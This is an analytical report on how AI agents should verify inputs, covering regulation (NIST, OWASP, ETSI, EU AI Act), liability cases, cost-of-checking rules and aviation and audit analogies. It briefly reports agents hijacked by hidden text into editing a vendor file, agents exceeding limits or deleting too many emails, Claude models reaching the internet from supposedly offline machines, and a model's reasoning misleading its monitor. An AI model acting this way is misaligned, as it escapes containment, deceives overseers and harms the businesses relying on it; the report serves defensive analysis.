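|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an attachment leads the agent to edit the vendor file | No | Yes |
| The agent edits the vendor file on its own initiative, against company rules | Yes, if the change is significant | Possibly |
| The agent pays the account on file, which the supplier closed months ago | No | No |

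Separating the first two events makes sense because a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its limits unprompted need different fixes. The third event fits neither definition, but the payment still goes wrong.

Anthropic had raised a related problem in its response to NIST in March. All seven examples in NIST's guide to incident response begin with "an attacker", and the older definition mostly concerns acts "without lawful authority". Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent, which has permission to delete emails and has not been attacked, deletes every email that fits either description.

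NIST may eventually close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update the guide and is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The October practices focus more on containing agents than on checking what they read. Operators should state the scope of each task clearly, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. They should also test their controls before relying on them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular did this with the machines that were supposed to be offline, and Claude models reached the internet from them.

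One practice that does concern inputs, noted by the National Law Review, is for developers to treat anything a monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor reading it. During an investigation, people should verify key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. This precaution is sensible because Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning had already misled a monitor.

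### OWASP's list and ETSI's baseline

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, released a list of the top ten risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). Hundreds of experts contributed to it. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, several entries concern inputs, including malicious content that changes an agent's goal, poisoned inputs that lead it to misuse a legitimate tool, and compromised tools or prompts. Developers can use the list to decide what to test, but not to determine how much protection is enough.

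ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a formal standard from a European standards body that applies to AI systems in general, not specifically to agents. According to Wired-Gov, it sets minimum security measures for an AI system's whole life and covers indirect prompt injection and tampering with data and models. It builds on a British government code of practice, which the government plans to update to match the standard.

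ETSI's baseline standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. A company that follows a standard officially linked to an EU law can normally presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation, so following ETSI's baseline doesn't appear to give a company that benefit under the AI Act.

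### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders who try to manipulate them, for example with inputs designed to make a model err. Most guidance for agents gives little attention to honest mistakes, but Article 15 covers them as well as attacks. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but doesn't specify which inputs a system must check.

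Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control that data. A company controls its vendor file, for example, but not the emails that suppliers send.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay is meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be put in place first, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament,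 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records.

Many agents will remain outside these rules even then. An agent that screens job applicants is probably covered, but one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't, because that isn't one of the listed fields. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system in a listed field that is on the market before December 2, 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards (systems for public authorities are treated separately). Developers update agents constantly, so how many existing agents must comply will depend largely on which updates count as substantial.

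### What industry and campaigners asked NIST to do

Industry groups mostly asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks and keep its guidance voluntary. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that early mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Two banking associations asked for technology-neutral guidance with practical examples that companies can adapt to their own risks.

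CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, wants the government to define safety outcomes and let companies choose how to reach them. It accepts that inputs are a problem even when they contain no instructions, since people can manipulate the product listings, reviews and metadata that agents act on. It writes that such data needs careful validation and trust boundaries. CCIA also wants people to approve consequential actions such as financial transfers, but not routine ones such as looking up information.

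Anthropic likewise warned that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs too early. In its filing, it acknowledges weaknesses that rules would address, including planted instructions. Another is that a false or outdated fact saved in an agent's memory can influence its actions long after the source has gone. Anthropic wants NIST to focus on common terms and ways of measuring security.

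The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for much more. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) recommends that organisations treat advanced agents as unverified until someone demonstrates otherwise, and that people with no commercial interest in an agent identify its risks. It calls for testers to try to plant instructions through every data source the agent will use, and for oversight to increase with the agent's autonomy, its authority and the difficulty of reversing its actions. Mallah also wants companies to be required to disclose an agent's components and their origins.

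To test every data source, a company would first have to list the sources its agent relies on, and that list would be useful too. Aviation companies already have to know where their data comes from, because their duty to validate it depends on who supplied it.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the filings and found that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and others want at least one fixed control outside the model. Perplexity's view, set out by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, draws on its experience of running agents for millions of users. Mallah wants fixed controls to be the main defence, on the grounds that they cannot be deceived. That claim is too strong. Nobody can persuade a fixed control, but it can still act on a false reading, as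 MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

The main disagreement is about who should check agents and whether checks should be compulsory. Industry has a good case against prescribed methods while designs are changing quickly. The case for outside testing is also strong, because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past most of the defences they examined, even though those defences had done well in their developers' own tests.

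Who is responsible for checking inputs is also an open question. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists input validation among the practices for deployers, the companies that put agents into use. It describes protection against planted instructions and corrupted memory as work that developers still have to do. This division is convenient for developers. A deployer can check whether an account number matches its records, but it can't see how much weight the model gives to an email.

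### Who bears the loss

Courts have considered who should pay when older automated systems go wrong, including in one case that arose from a missing input. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off the outside price data its own trading program needed. The program stopped placing orders, which left few offers on the exchange. Quoine's software then classified two customers' loans as too risky and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2, a trading firm, had offered that price because its program used a fallback price when it lacked enough market data.

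Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract, under which completed trades were irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 had known about. Because the programs had only followed fixed rules, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote them, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake. Quoine, which had let its system run without good data, therefore had to pay.

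This reasoning may not transfer easily to agents. A programmer can explain why a fixed program has a certain fallback price, but the developer of a language model can't say in advance what an agent will do with a particular email.

Other organisations have had to answer for their automated systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In this case, the system produced the false information and the customer relied on it. Knight Capital likewise bore the loss when one of its trading desks quoted prices based on test data.

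Voluntary guidance could affect such disputes, because courts in negligence cases ask whether a company took reasonable care. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care and to be adopted in insurance terms and federal purchasing. The National Law Review predicts the same for the October practices. A company that let its agent pay a changed account without an independent check might then have to explain why it ignored the published advice.

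### Compared with aviation

| Element | Aviation data | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Named authoritative sources | State publications, official government sources and suppliers with an FAA letter | The six security agencies tell organisations to keep their own registry of trusted components, but name no data sources |
| Graded rigour | Checks increase with the harm that bad data could do | The six agencies match human approval to the stakes, and the AI Act's requirements depend on the field of use |
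| Numerical targets | Maximum failure rates for aircraft systems, but none in ICAO's data integrity classes | The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy, but sets no minimum |
| Audits | A yearly internal audit, plus FAA audits according to risk | The October practices recommend outside auditors, and under the AI Act most providers in the listed fields will assess themselves |
| Error reporting | Suppliers warn customers and the FAA within 72 hours of finding a safety-related error | The October practices encourage voluntary reports, and the AI Act will require reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

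Rules for agents therefore include some grading by risk and early provisions for audits and incident reports. They don't list the sources whose data an agent may use without validating it, so each company has to draw up its own list.

Error reporting also differs between aviation and agents. An aviation supplier must warn its customers about faulty data, even if no aircraft has used it yet. Reports about agents cover incidents or near-misses and go mainly to authorities and to parties whose systems an agent has compromised. These rules don't clearly require a company that sells supplier records to other firms' agents to tell those firms if it finds a wrong account number in the records.

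Numerical targets are at an even earlier stage. Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. If those figures applied to single actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%. By comparison, Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS allowed a failure probability of one in 100,000.

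TechNet and CCIA both cite aviation as a model of regulation by outcome. That approach requires measuring the outcome, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure how secure an agent is. CCIA cites the FAA's 2025 changes for recreational and light-sport aircraft, but the FAA regulates procedures as well as outcomes for the navigation data that airliners use.

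## Where checking is not possible and where the comparison with safety engineering fails

An agent can't check an input when no check exists, however strict the rule. Sometimes a check exists but relies on the same source as the input, takes too long or costs too much.

### A contest with only one source

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

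An agent that tried to check the article would have found no denial, because nobody publishes a list of contests that didn't happen. It could have treated the lack of other reports as a warning, since a real contest would probably have received some local coverage. But that reasoning doesn't work for minor facts, such as a small supplier's new address, which may appear in only one place even when it is correct.

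A reader's comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later answer from the chatbot Grok, which correctly described Germain's article as a deliberate fake. By then Germain had revealed the hoax, so there was a second account to find. Until a second account exists, an agent can only report that it has a single source and avoid doing anything important based on it.

### Checks that rely on the same source

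In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had tried to check a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, but ChatGPT was the source he needed to check, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The same problem can arise when one AI system audits another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence by who controls it, whether it shares a model family, tools or safeguards with the system it audits, and whether its evidence goes beyond that system's own reports. Ghanem adds that knowing who could have altered a record doesn't establish what the record covers. A tamper-proof log of an agent's payments, for example, may not include the email that prompted them.

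Every check eventually relies on something unchecked. A call to the supplier relies on the phone number in the vendor file, which relies on the clerk who entered it. A company has to stop checking somewhere, and a sensible place is at a record that the suspected mistake or forger could not have affected.

### Promises and intentions

Suppose a supplier promises to deliver on Friday if the agent pays today. No record can confirm that it will, because the delivery hasn't happened yet. The agent can check whether the supplier has the goods in stock and whether it delivered on time in the past, but these facts only help the agent predict what the supplier will do. The supplier may also change its mind, or may never have meant to deliver.

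Auditors have the same difficulty when the value of an asset depends on whether a company's managers intend to keep it. Under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, auditors get managers' statements of intent in writing, but these are not sufficient evidence on their own. A buyer can also change the terms so that the seller's promise matters less, for example by paying on delivery.

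### Answers that come too late

Pilots receive a collision-avoidance order at most about 35 seconds before two aircraft are closest, so they have to start responding within seconds. Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes. An agent can take many actions before anyone has checked the first. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a person can't audit every action of a fast agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

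*Look Before You Leap* uses a fixed program to examine each action before it runs. This works only if the action contains something the program can check. Suppose an agent is adding a line to a file. If its instruction is "insert after line 12" and the file has changed since the agent read it, the new line will go in the wrong place without any error. If the agent has to quote the line it is inserting after, a program can compare the quotation with the file and refuse the edit when they differ. Similarly, if a payment order states the supplier's name as well as the account number, the bank can check that they match.

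Such a program will sometimes refuse a valid action, but the agent can then try again. The method assumes that the agent's mistakes are unintentional and that nobody is trying to deceive it.

### Checks that cost more than the task

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents that rely on facts remembered from earlier sessions, some of them out of date. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents that never checked completed 35.5% of tasks and did harm in 19.5%. When they checked before every action with outside effects, harm fell to 8.5%, but task completion fell to 11%. Only 55% of the safe actions went ahead, presumably because the checks were imperfect and each agent had a limited budget for them.

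### A rule for when to check

A company can estimate whether a check is worth making. Let *p* be the chance that the input is wrong, *q* the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* the loss from acting on it. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With a check, it is (1 − q)pL plus the cost of the check. The check is therefore worthwhile when:

p × q × L > cost of the check

Suppose one changed bank account in 500 is wrong, a telephone call exposes nine errors in ten, and the invoice is for $40,000:

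0.002 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $72

The company should make the call if it costs less than $72. For a $400 invoice, the same call would be worth only 72 cents.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check also wrongly holds 1% of good payments, at a cost of $200 each, that adds about $2 to the cost of each check, so the call is worth up to about $70.

Manufacturers have long used a similar rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives his example of a factory that tested every circuit it put in its televisions. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. In fact, 0.015% were. Each television had 60 circuits, so the factory was wasting nearly $18 per television.

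Under Deming's rule, a factory inspects either every part or none, because if all parts are equally likely to be bad, a test worth running on one part is worth running on all. The rule holds only while the supplier's process is stable, so a factory that stops routine inspection still has to sample enough parts to confirm that the process hasn't changed. Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that in some, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

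### When to decline without checking

Unlike a circuit, a fact can be safe to rely on for one use and risky for another. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before it ships something valuable.

For a very valuable item, an imperfect check may not be enough. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and not shipping costs $20. If the check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to:

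(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.012

For a $5,000 item, this leaves an expected loss of about $61, which is more than the $20 cost of not shipping. The agent should decline whatever the check finds, so it shouldn't pay for the check. With these figures, the best decisions are:

| Value of the item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below about $51 | Ship without checking |
| About $51 to $1,540 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
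| Above about $1,540 | Don't ship |

The simpler rule leaves out the cost of not shipping when the check fails, so it would call for checking any item worth more than about $11. A perfect check at the same price would remove the upper limit.

Wang and colleagues built a program that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. When they raised only the possible loss, the program checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In a second simulation, ToolSandbox, it allowed no harmful actions, but it allowed an action of any kind in only 44% of cases. Agents that checked everything still took a harmful action in 23.7% of cases, partly because some facts could not be checked. Someone may also have to set the size of each loss by hand, and a wrong figure changes, without warning, what the agent is allowed to do.

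### Why the rule weakens against an adversary

In the cost rule, *p* is a fixed property of the input. Against an adversary, it depends on where the company checks.

Suppose the call about a changed account costs $30. With the earlier figures, it is worthwhile only for invoices above about $16,700, so the company calls about those and pays the rest without checking. A forger who learns this will ask for $16,000. If enough forgers do this and the share of false changes below the limit rises from 0.2% to 2%, the company should be calling about every invoice above about $1,670. It won't see the rise in its records until it has lost money.

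Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that the calculation can fail even if the attacker never learns the defender's rule. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. With no defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against B, saving 900,000 of those people, or partly against both, saving 800,000 whichever attack succeeds. Defending against B is the obvious choice because B looks more likely to succeed.

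But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. In the 40% of cases where it won't, the attacker switches to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are then:

Defend against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defend against both: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000

Someone who wants to defraud a company can do similar research by sending its agent harmless emails and seeing which ones it acts on. When a defender doesn't know what an attacker may learn, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest loss in the worst case. Cox's earlier paper, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), criticised a formula, much like the cost rule, that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect.

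### Ticket inspectors in Munich

Game theorists have studied how often to check people who may cheat. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Let *f* be the fare, *b* the fine and *e* the cost of checking one passenger. If inspectors check a share *f/b* of passengers, the expected fine equals the fare, and a passenger gains nothing by cheating. If a share *e/b* of passengers cheat, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, and the inspector gains nothing by checking more or less. When both shares hold, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

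With a fare of €2, a fine of €40 and a cost of €1 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% would travel without a ticket. This cheating rate is the break-even point of the cost rule, where the rule favours neither checking nor not checking. Strategic cheating therefore tends to push *p* to that point.

In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines from fare dodgers brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that the checks weren't truly random, and regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors first. This suggests that an agent should check some small payments at random, as well as all the large ones. The company has to hide which payments it checks, but not how often it checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing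 to it.

Random checks deter people only if they lose something when caught. If a forger would gain $5,000 and lose only the $50 spent preparing the email, a company would have to catch more than 99% of forgeries to make the attempt unprofitable. Changed bank details therefore need to be checked every time, whatever the past error rate. The cost rule is still useful for honest errors, such as an outdated address in a file that outsiders can't edit.

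### How agents differ from aircraft and factories

A runway's elevation is a number in known units, so a program can reject any figure above the elevation of the world's highest airport, but an email has no comparable range to check. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) describes the change from traditional software to AI as a move from structured inputs to raw data and from explicit logic to statistical models. Engineers also usually rely on small input errors having small effects, but changing one word in an email can change which action a language-model agent takes.

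Failure rates are also harder to use because attackers, unlike sensor faults, adapt to defences. A measured rate of successful attacks on an agent holds only until someone finds a better attack.

Conventional safety functions are fixed, whereas a user can give an agent a new task every day. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why this matters in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Engineering a critical system starts with describing its environment, stating what it must do and analysing what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure in the later work of verifying that the finished system meets its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers did not establish that those requirements covered every hazard, as with MCAS and its single sensor.

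The early steps are especially hard for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer doesn't know where others will use it. A company that builds an agent for one purpose can do more of this work, but it still can't analyse every task in advance. The later steps are difficult too, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works.

Approval is also slow in aviation. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after the second crash. AI companies replace their models faster than that. Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of models under attack included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by October OpenAI was publishing results for GPT-6 Sol. A 20-month approval process would usually end after the company had replaced the model. It is more practical to examine the parts that change slowly, such as the spending cap in the bank's software, and to retest the agent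 whenever its model changes.

### The case for existing principles

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners think organisations should handle agents within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that face many of the same threats, so proven principles such as layered defences and continuous monitoring still apply. But they accept that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

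Samani and Atkeson similarly argue that a system could adjust how much it relies on a language model, as engineered systems have long done with noisy sensors and faulty software. For example, some navigation software gives a sensor less weight as its readings become less certain, and other methods discount old results when a source's reliability changes. They acknowledge that there are still few studies of doing this with language models, and that a reliability estimate holds only for inputs like those tested. The estimate may therefore not hold for a forged email, which may be quite unlike those inputs.

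Joshua Achiam of OpenAI went further in 2021, writing that adopting the usual safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, partly a reply to him, observes that other engineers normally start by writing a detailed specification, but almost nobody working on the alignment of very advanced AI treats this as the most important task.

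Defenders of the comparison can also point out that aviation relies on much data that its users don't check. Faulkner discusses American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The crew had entered "R" for a nearby radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by that letter. The flight computer's database used "R" for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. The crew should have noticed, but they had also received a chart and a database that didn't match.

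Faulkner also criticises the assumption that verifying a system's software makes it safe with any data. Re-validating a system can take more effort after a change of data than after a simple change of software. The same warning applies to a company that tests its agent with one set of documents and then gives it another.

The defenders are right that the general principles of safety engineering apply to agents. Independent limits, minimal access and defined safe states work because they don't require anyone to predict what the model will do. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend that engineers compensate for a component with only weak assurance by adding another, such as a well-tested guard that checks actions as the system runs. The quantitative methods of safety engineering transfer much less well, because nobody can give a dependable failure rate for an agent that reads emails from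 strangers.

### Reasonable reliance in auditing

Auditors may be a better comparison than engineers in some ways. They read documents in many formats, can't check everything, and know that the people who supply their evidence may want to deceive them.

*AS 1105*, a standard set by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires auditors of listed companies to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and an original is more reliable than a copy. Auditors don't have to be experts in detecting forged documents. But if something suggests that a document isn't authentic, or if two sources conflict, they have to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter.

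Paragraph .10A, a recent addition, covers outside information that a company could have changed before giving it to its auditor, such as an electronic bank statement. According to PCAOB (2025), the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, and must also carry out tests. An agent that gets a web page through a search tool likewise needs to consider both the page's author and the tool.

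The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, and auditors have found it difficult to apply. The CAQ, an association of US audit firms, wrote that discussions with the PCAOB's staff had not been enough and asked for guidance or amendments (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB issued a policy statement that September and worked examples in October. If trained auditors need examples to apply the rule, an agent will probably need them too.

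### The lawyer's duty to inquire

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its factual claims have support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". According to the official notes, relevant circumstances include how much time the lawyer had and whether the lawyer had to rely on the client for the facts. The rule therefore allows for cases in which checking would take too long or no independent record exists.

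A lawyer may include a claim that still lacks evidence if further investigation is likely to provide it, but must specifically identify the claim as lacking evidence. ICAO has a similar approach to aeronautical data that a national service can't verify. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* presented invented court decisions as real without identifying them as unverified, even though they could have looked them up in a legal database.

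### What reasonable reliance would require of an agent

An agent held to this standard could accept ordinary documents until it had a reason for doubt. If an invoice showed the usual amount and the account on file, the agent could pay it without calling to confirm. A new bank account would be a reason for doubt, and the agent would have to resolve it or hold the payment. The agent would also have to know who had handled each input, check further when more was at stake, and state clearly what it could not confirm.

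Acting on doubt is hardest for current agents. Agents in the online retail experiment usually missed plausible wrong values, and open models using the faulty catalogue usually gave a wrong number despite a warning. Auditors must also resist pressure from the people they audit, but the permit agent gave in to its user. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines this weakness in agents that make audit judgments. Until agents improve, a program outside the model should make them act on the most important reasons for doubt, such as a change of bank details.

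Professional duties also depend on penalties. A regulator can bar an auditor who ignores warning signs, and a judge can fine a lawyer, but neither penalty would deter an agent. The duty therefore has to fall on the company that uses the agent. To show that its reliance was reasonable, the company would need a record of what the agent read, what it checked and what it accepted without checking.
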